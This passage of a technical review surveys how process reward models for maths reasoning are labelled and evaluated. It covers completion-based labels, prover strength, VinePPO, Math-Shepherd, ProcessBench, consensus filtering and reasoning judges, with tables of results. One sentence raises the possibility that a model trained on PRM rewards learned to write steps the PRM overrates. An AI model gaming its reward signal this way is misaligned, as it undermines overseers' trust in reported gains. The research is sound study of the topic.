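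The learner started at about γ = 5, and provers with γ between 8 and 15 helped it. If each of the 14 other tokens has a weight of 1, these provers write the next correct token between 36% and 52% of the time. With a prover at γ = 10, the learner solved the task perfectly after 350 updates. Weaker and stronger provers did not help, and their advantages were close to zero at most prefixes.

Strong provers did harm when the rewards were success values instead of advantages, as shown by the models that learned to restate the question. Setlur and colleagues write that such models only rephrase the problem and fail to solve it, but in all four examples in their appendix, the model applies a formula after the heading "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one, it correctly gives 5n + 10 as the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n. In another, it sets up the right formula for the number of four-person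 committees from a club of 25 but answers 104,005 instead of 12,650.

### The learner as its own completer

PPO, the standard method, normally trains a second model alongside the learner to predict the learner's chance of success at each point. PPO uses this value network's predictions to compute the advantages. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) removed the network and estimated each value by letting the current learner finish the solution nine times. It kept PPO's other settings the same and trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH.

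The new method reached higher test accuracy than ordinary PPO on both datasets with both models. The extra completions slowed each update from 312 to 583 seconds for the 7B model and from 80 to 380 seconds for the 1.1B model. But the method needed so many fewer updates that it matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about two-thirds of the time PPO took with the 7B model, and one-third with the 1.1B model.

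Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the value network's predictions against the true success rate at each step, which they estimated from 256 completions. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that estimate. The network's accuracy started low and rose to 65% on MATH with the 7B model, while estimates from nine completions were correct 70% to 90% of the time.

That comparison is a little misleading, because an estimate from nine completions can only be a multiple of one-ninth. The nearest multiples to 0.5 are 0.44 and 0.56, so an estimate can never count as correct when the true success rate is 0.5. The high accuracy must come mostly from steps where the learner nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. This agrees with their finding that most steps barely change the learner's chance of success.

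In a second, more telling test, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so hardly more often than the one in five expected by chance. Estimates from completions ranked the best step first much more often.

However, the network seemed well trained by a standard measure, as its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the true values. The two results are compatible because a success value depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as on the step. A network that can distinguish hard problems from easy ones can predict most of the variation without identifying the best next step.

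A PRM trained on completion labels could have the same weakness, since it also predicts success values. But it has some advantages over PPO's network, because its target policy stays fixed and each training step comes with several completions instead of one final result. The network's failure is a reason to test PRMs on steps that share a prefix, but it isn't direct evidence that PRMs fail.

A single advantage estimated from nine completions is still very noisy. In one example, the learner must write (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction. One correct line gets an advantage of −0.3, and the next gets +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues comment that neither line is a real mistake or a real insight. With success rates near 0.5, the standard error of such an advantage is 0.24, so values of this size can easily arise by chance.

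Setlur and colleagues argue that using the learner as its own prover brings much smaller gains than using a separate prover, because it leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. But their analysis and artificial task assume exact values, so they leave out the benefit of VinePPO, which comes from reducing noise. VinePPO's average update is the same for any number of completions, yet the 1.1B model's accuracy rose as that number went from one to three to nine. A separate prover might well add to the benefit of less noise, but neither paper compares the methods on the same model.

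### Later tests, and completers that reason at length

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (April 2026) includes a partial replication, which compares ordinary completion labels with labels that add an advantage under a separate prover. An 8B Qwen model generated eight completions from each step of 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions. For the second set of labels, a 1.5B maths model was the prover and generated four more completions per step. A 4B PRM was then trained on each set.

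The PRM trained on the prover's advantage scored 49.6 on PRMBench, a test of finding faulty steps, while the PRM trained on ordinary labels scored 38.8. When the PRMs chose among solutions to MATH problems, accuracy was 47.2% with the prover's advantage and 45.4% with ordinary labels. AUC, a measure of how well scores separate two groups, was nearly the same (0.757 and 0.759). Labelling steps with the prover's advantage took 2.38 times as many tokens as ordinary labelling.

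These results partly agree with Setlur and colleagues' finding that a small prover can be useful. With four completions, the standard error of an advantage can reach 0.35, so the comparison may understate the prover's benefit. The comparison also introduced the advantage and the prover together, so it can't separate their effects, and it used only one prover, so it can't show which prover strength is best.

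The question of how strong the roll-out policy should be also arises for models that write long solutions and correct themselves. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains a value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek models. It branches several roll-outs off random points of each roll-in and labels every token in a roll-out with the final result. For the roll-outs, the paper recommends a model that takes little compute to run, such as a distilled version of a large reasoning model. This model need not be the strongest available, but its answers should be varied and sometimes right.

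*Beyond Correctness* (2026) cuts the learner's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and has a different model, called the receiver, continue from there once. The learner earns an extra reward if the receiver reaches the right answer. The receiver is therefore a roll-out policy, and the reward is a soft label from a single completion. If the receiver could solve the problem without help, nearly every text would earn the reward, so the choice of receiver matters for the same reason as the choice of prover.

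*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) measures how results depend on the roll-out policy. It gives models partial reasoning written by other models, then either makes them answer at once or lets them continue reasoning. On AIME, a maths competition, and on logic puzzles, accuracy stayed low until late in the text when the receiving model had to answer at once. Models that could continue reasoning often did better with a partial text. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, they did well even with no text.

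The success value of a step can change a lot even when the completing model stays the same, because the roll-out policy includes the conditions under which the model continues. This matters especially for models that check their own work. If such a model can reason for long enough, it may recover from most mistakes, and the step advantages estimated from its roll-outs would be close to zero, like those of a Best-of-32 prover on easy problems.

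### Why a perfect reference helps and a near-perfect prover does not

In both lines of research, the best roll-out policy depended on the learner, but the results seem to conflict on how strong that policy should be. Rolling out with the optimal reference policy produced the best parser, whereas very strong provers were of little use for maths.

This is because even the optimal reference policy cannot restore a link that the parser has lost, whereas a strong maths solver can discard a bad step and start again. The better the solver is at this, the less its results depend on the step.

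A strong completer could therefore be informative if it never revised earlier steps. In the cookie problem, a model that calculates perfectly but accepts every earlier line would always answer 5 after the slip 8 × 10 = 80 and 6 after a correct step. Its labels would separate right from wrong steps as sharply as the optimal reference separates parsing decisions. Forcing a model to answer at once would not produce such a completer, because it prevents the model from doing the remaining work as well as from revising earlier steps.

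A weak policy also fails differently in the two fields. A parser that acts arbitrarily still gets some links right, so its roll-outs produce varied losses that can mislead the learner. A prover that acted arbitrarily would almost never reach the right answer to a maths problem, so its advantages would all be near zero, which wastes computation but doesn't mislead the learner. A prover that succeeds fairly often, but by methods that don't suit the learner, is more harmful.

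Including the learner's own results partly protects against this. In parsing, it limited the loss from an arbitrary reference to about one point. Setlur and colleagues get similar protection from the final-answer reward, which always reflects the learner's current ability. A PRM trained once on a fixed completer's labels lacks this correction. To add it, a developer would have to draw new completions from the learner as it changes, which is the most compute-intensive part of VinePPO.

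## Trained models compared: choosing answers and finding errors

Wang and colleagues trained PRMs on one fixed set of labels, then used them to choose among finished solutions and to reward a smaller model during training. They did not draw new completions as the smaller model changed. Both uses worked at first, but once the rewards had improved the smaller model, the PRM became less useful for choosing among its solutions.

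### Math-Shepherd's gains

In the selection test, the PRM picked one of 256 solutions to each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method picked a correct answer. The MATH results cover 500 problems.

| Generator | Benchmark | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
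| LLaMA2-70B | MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

Some of the PRM's six leads are small (1.7 points on MATH is eight or nine problems), but it did best in every row.

Reinforcement learning with a reward from the PRM after every step raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using an ORM to give a reward only at the end raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step rewards account for a little over a third of the PRM's gain on each benchmark.

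The improved Mistral model then generated 256 new solutions to each problem. On MATH, the PRM's picks were right 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for a majority vote. Before the training, the PRM had led 37.3% to 35.1%. On GSM8K, the PRM stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original PRM was too weak to supervise the improved model. The roll-in theorem describes the same problem, since the PRM had learned from prefixes that other, weaker models wrote. Training on the PRM's rewards may also have taught Mistral to write steps that the PRM overrates. But this can't fully explain the result, because the ORM also fell behind the majority vote on MATH (41.3%), and Mistral had never trained on the ORM's rewards.

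A mismatch in roll-in may also have helped Math-Shepherd in another comparison. Its data produced a better PRM for choosing MATH solutions than PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to Math-Shepherd having four times as much data, and partly to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 rather than the kind of open model under test. The comparison therefore can't show which labels were better.

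### Four sets of labels, two tests

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, controlled more of these conditions. They trained 7B PRMs from the same starting model on four sets of labels. The first two sets, both labeled from completions, were the Math-Shepherd data and a larger set they made the same way with newer Qwen models. For the third, they kept the solutions from their own set but had a 72B language model judge each step. The fourth was PRM800K.

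They tested each PRM on two tasks. One was to choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. The other was to find the first error, if any, in each ProcessBench solution. A PRM that finds it in a share a of the faulty solutions and accepts a share b of the faultless ones gets an F1 score of

2ab / (a + b).

This average stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a PRM that accepts everything scores 0.

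| Training labels | Solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing among eight (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Majority vote | – | – | 66.2% |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data came last on both tests, and the other three ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. The human-labelled PRM was the best at finding errors, though it was trained on the fewest solutions, but it was slightly worse at choosing answers than the PRM trained on Qwen completions. None of the four chose answers better than a majority vote.

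The PRM trained on Qwen completions and the one trained on the judge's labels are the only pair that differ just in their labels. The human-labelled PRM was also trained on different solutions, all to MATH problems, although it did best on the harder benchmarks as well.

### Why success values find errors badly on hard problems

ProcessBench results differ greatly between easy and hard problems, which the average does not show. The table lists the results separately for GSM8K and for OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

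| Training labels | GSM8K: errors found | GSM8K: faultless solutions accepted | OlympiadBench: errors found | OlympiadBench: faultless solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 46.4% | 95.9% | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Completions, Qwen data | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judge model | 44.0% | 99.0% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Human | 53.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 87.3% |

On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Qwen completions found more errors than the others, but on OlympiadBench it rejected more than half of the error-free solutions. An estimate of success value should behave this way. On an easy problem, a completer nearly always succeeds after a sound step, so its success rate is a good guide to correctness. On a hard problem, it may fail even after a sound step, as the weak completer did after step C, the start of the long addition. A PRM that learned step C's average hard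 label of 0.34 would flag the step as an error at any cut-off above that.

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data failed differently, by accepting almost everything. One possible reason is again the roll-in, since the PRM's training solutions came from weaker models, whose mistakes may have been easier to recognise than those in ProcessBench.

### Why they do better at choosing

A choice among finished solutions counts as right if the final answer is right, and completion labels are closely tied to the final answer. Nothing remains to complete after the last step, so its label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A solution with a wrong answer always has a 0 on its last step, and possibly on earlier steps too.

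Annotators also give a 0 to some solutions with right answers. Suppose a model adds the numbers from 1 to 60, starts with the mistaken step B (30 pairs that each sum to 60), later corrects the error and answers 1,830. An annotator marks step B as wrong, but its completion label is 1 because a strong completer usually corrects the error. Picking this solution counts as a success in the selection test, but a PRM that rejects it for its bad step may pick a wrong answer instead.

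Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation, but they look at solutions with right answers. They had people read such solutions from four benchmarks and found that the share with flawed steps rose with problem difficulty. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with right answers but flawed steps. Going by the published percentages, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in about 19 of them, and the human-labelled PRM in about 174.

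Qwen's 72B ORM also did much better at choosing answers than at finding errors. It chose right answers 68.9% of the time, almost as often as the best 72B PRM in the study (69.3%). On ProcessBench, which tests error finding, the ORM scored 38.9, while the PRM scored 78.3.

Zhang and colleagues also found that several released PRMs often gave their lowest score to the last step. Math-Shepherd's own PRM did so in more than 40% of solutions. They think PRMs have drifted from judging steps to judging outcomes because developers optimise them for choosing answers. But the labels alone would produce some of this pattern, because the success value at the last step is always zero when the answer is wrong.

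### How to combine the step scores

Zhang and colleagues multiplied a solution's step scores to get a single number for choosing between solutions. That makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct given the steps before it, but a success value already takes the earlier steps into account. In the cookie problem, the values along the correct solution were 0.70, 0.95 and 1.00. Their product is 0.67, although the last value already covers the whole solution. The product also penalises a correct solution for passing through a difficult point.

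Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last score for PRMs trained on completions. Their results only partly support this. With the Math-Shepherd data, using the last score raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.4%, but the product did better for two released PRMs trained the same way as Math-Shepherd's. When a 72B generator wrote the solutions, the product was at least slightly better for all of these PRMs, mostly because of one multiple-choice benchmark.

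The scoring rule also makes the reversal between the two tests less certain. The human-labelled PRM reached 65.6% using the lowest step score and 64.9% using the product of the step scores. This 0.7-point difference is most of the 1.0-point gap between human labels and Qwen completions. The study does establish that PRMs whose scores differ by 28 points at finding errors can be nearly equal at choosing answers.

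### Keeping only the labels that agree

Completion labels and the judge model's labels contain different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues combined them. They kept a solution only if both sets of labels had the first error at the same step, a method they call consensus filtering. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these solutions was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs were almost equally good at choosing answers.

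*Athena* similarly keeps labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. A judge that reads the step has an advantage over a second completer because it doesn't have to solve the rest of the problem, so it should be less likely to fail on the same hard steps as the first.

Hard and soft labels gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels did much better on both tests when training used only the 1.5 million that passed the filter. After filtering, a hard label usually agrees with the judge about whether a step is correct. A soft label still varies with the difficulty of the rest of the problem, so many correct steps get less than 1. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one success in eight completions for a label of 1, and results got worse as the requirement rose.

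After filtering, the labels are no longer unbiased estimates of cost-to-go. The filter removes solutions where success value and correctness indicate different steps, so the remaining labels are closer to correctness labels.

Zhang and colleagues trained their released PRMs on hard labels with this filter. The 7B model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, more often than majority voting did. The 72B judge that filtered its training data scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly. This suggests that the completions added something the judge lacked, although the 7B model also started from a model specialised in maths. A later model from Xie and colleagues, trained on filtered and revised completion labels, scored 57.4 on ProcessBench.

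The 7B PRM still did not beat a majority vote when the generator was strong. Choosing among eight solutions from a 72B maths model, it picked a right answer 69.9% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the vote.

### Separate scores for correctness and success

A model can predict the two targets separately. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, trained a model called BiRM with two outputs. They trained one to predict whether each step is correct, using a judge model's labels, and the other to predict the success value, using soft labels based on eight completions.

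The idea comes from A*, a classic algorithm for finding the shortest path. A* ranks each point by g + h, where g is the cost of the path so far and h is an estimate of the cost-to-go. BiRM ranks a partial solution by

g + βh,

where g combines the correctness scores so far, h is the predicted success value and β sets its weight. The analogy is loose. In A*, g and h cover different parts of the path, whereas an early mistake in a solution can lower both of BiRM's scores, because the completer has to continue from the mistake.

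The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks when each model chose among 128, 256 or 512 solutions.

| Starting model | Majority vote | Correctness only | Completion labels only | BiRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 59.9% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 46.4% | 51.5% | 51.3% | 54.1% |

Each target did about equally well alone, and using both added one to three points. Some of this gain may come from averaging two imperfect scores. Chen and colleagues also combined an existing ORM with an existing PRM trained on completion labels. Neither had learned step correctness, but together they reached 57.8% in one test, compared with 56.6% for the PRM alone.

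A separate test suggests that the two scores complement each other. The correctness model was better at detecting errors early in a solution, and the value model was better at detecting later ones. One would expect this if a completer has more chances to repair an early mistake, and more chances to go wrong after a sound early step.

In beam search on MATH, with 100 partial solutions sampled in total, the 7B BiRM reached 62.5% and the correctness model 60.7%. Chen and colleagues did not include a value model alone in this test, so the results don't show whether Zhang and colleagues are right to expect that success values guide search better.

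For BiRM's value output, soft labels did better than hard ones by at most 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels did better after filtering, but they wanted a single score for correctness. BiRM's other output handles correctness, so there is no reason for the value output to overstate the chance of success.

### A judge that reasons before it scores

The PRMs described so far take a step and output a number. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, trained a judge that first writes an analysis of the step and then gives a verdict. In reinforcement learning, the judge received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched a label based on 16 completions. Making the labels for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, even though the team had trained the generator to write fewer, longer steps.

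They compared three ways to turn success rates into labels. The first is the usual hard label. The second labels a step bad if its success rate falls too far below the previous step's. The third uses the score from Setlur and colleagues' beam search, which is the success rate plus a weighted change in value, measured for a best-of-4 prover.

The change in value can catch an error that a hard label misses, such as the slip in the cookie problem. The slip lowers the success rate from 0.70 to 0.10, but there is still an 81% chance that at least one of 16 completions succeeds, which would give it a hard label of 1. For a best-of-4 prover, the rate falls by 0.65, from 0.99 to 0.34. With the weight of 0.8 that Xiong and colleagues used for their 7B model, the combined score is 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.65 = −0.42, so the step counts as bad. But step C, which is sound, would also count as bad under both relative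 labels, because it lowers the weak completer's success rate from 0.20 to 0.05.

The table gives ProcessBench scores for the 7B model.

| Label | Ordinary PRM | Judge that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Success rate plus weighted change | 39.7 | 61.9 |
| Ratio to the previous success rate | 35.7 | 60.5 |

Relative labels were clearly better for the 7B judge, but the ratio did worst for an ordinary 7B PRM, and the three labels were within 1.4 points of each other for a 1.5B judge. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless say that relative labels are consistently better.

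How the model uses the labels has a larger effect. With ratio labels, reinforcement learning reached 47.9 without a written analysis, and adding the analysis raised this by 12.6 points. A judge that reasons through a step can find errors itself, so it need not repeat all of the completer's mistakes.

Improvements in finding errors again led to smaller improvements in answer accuracy. Xiong and colleagues had the 7B generator write one step at a time and rewrite any step the judge rejected, up to five times. With the judge trained on the combined label, average accuracy on two sets of problems rose from 57.4% to 63.2%. The ordinary PRM trained on the same labels reached 61.5%, although its ProcessBench score was 22 points lower.

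### Do judges still need step labels?

Step labels may not be necessary if much of the skill comes from the judge's own reasoning. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B judge to write an analysis, mark every step and predict whether the whole solution is right. They rewarded only the prediction about the whole solution, and trained on 3,200 solutions without step labels.

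| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to judge, no further training | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Trained on completion labels (*SCAN*'s method) | 81.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| Trained on final verdicts only | 84.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 |

The PRM trained on completion labels scored slightly lower on average than the same model used as a judge without any training. It was much better on the easy GSM8K problems and much worse on the hard Omni-MATH ones, the pattern Zhang and colleagues had found with other models. A version of the 4B model that reasons at greater length improved from 60.3 to 85.2 when trained on final verdicts.

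Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the written analysis must reveal about the steps. It equals the uncertainty about the result before the analysis, minus terms for the judge's remaining mistakes about the result and for the uncertainty that would remain even knowing which steps were correct. The bound is weak where flawed steps often lead to right answers. On tasks for agents that use tools, where steps determine success less tightly, the same training raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

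Xiong and colleagues concluded that training a judge on step labels works much better than training it on final results, because their judge scored 61.9 and an earlier one trained only on final results scored 43.9. Results from Fan and colleagues, who started from newer models, weaken that conclusion, but both comparisons differ in more than the labels.

### Step labels in late 2026

Researchers still use completion labels, including outside mathematics. Gan and colleagues trained a PRM on filtered completion labels for the task of exposing bugs in programs, and its judgments matched human-verified labels on 77% of steps. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) scores an agent's progress by letting the agent finish the task several times from each point. In both cases, researchers can check results automatically and restart from an intermediate step.

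Many agents cannot return to an earlier step to try several continuations. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that an agent cannot take back an email or restore a deleted file. Other tasks have no simple check of the final result. In *FaithMed* (2026), a judge model instead compares each step of a medical search with a list of criteria, such as whether the step appraises the evidence it has retrieved. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) takes step scores for agents from a general-purpose model with no special training. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores only to decide where to run more roll-outs and leaves the final reward unchanged, which limits the harm a wrong score can do.

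Step scores also still have two meanings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step score as the probability that the partial solution leads to a right answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the probability that the step is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a strict form of correctness, under which a prefix with an error stays wrong whatever follows. The probability of reaching a right answer, by contrast, can rise again once the solver repairs the error.

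The judge in *GPRM* (2026) assesses a step's correctness by checking whether it is valid in itself, whether it still helps solve the problem, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. Because the judge needs those later steps, a model has to finish the solution before the judge can score a candidate step during a search. The judge then reads the whole roll-out, whereas Math-Shepherd's labels record only whether a roll-out's final answer was right.
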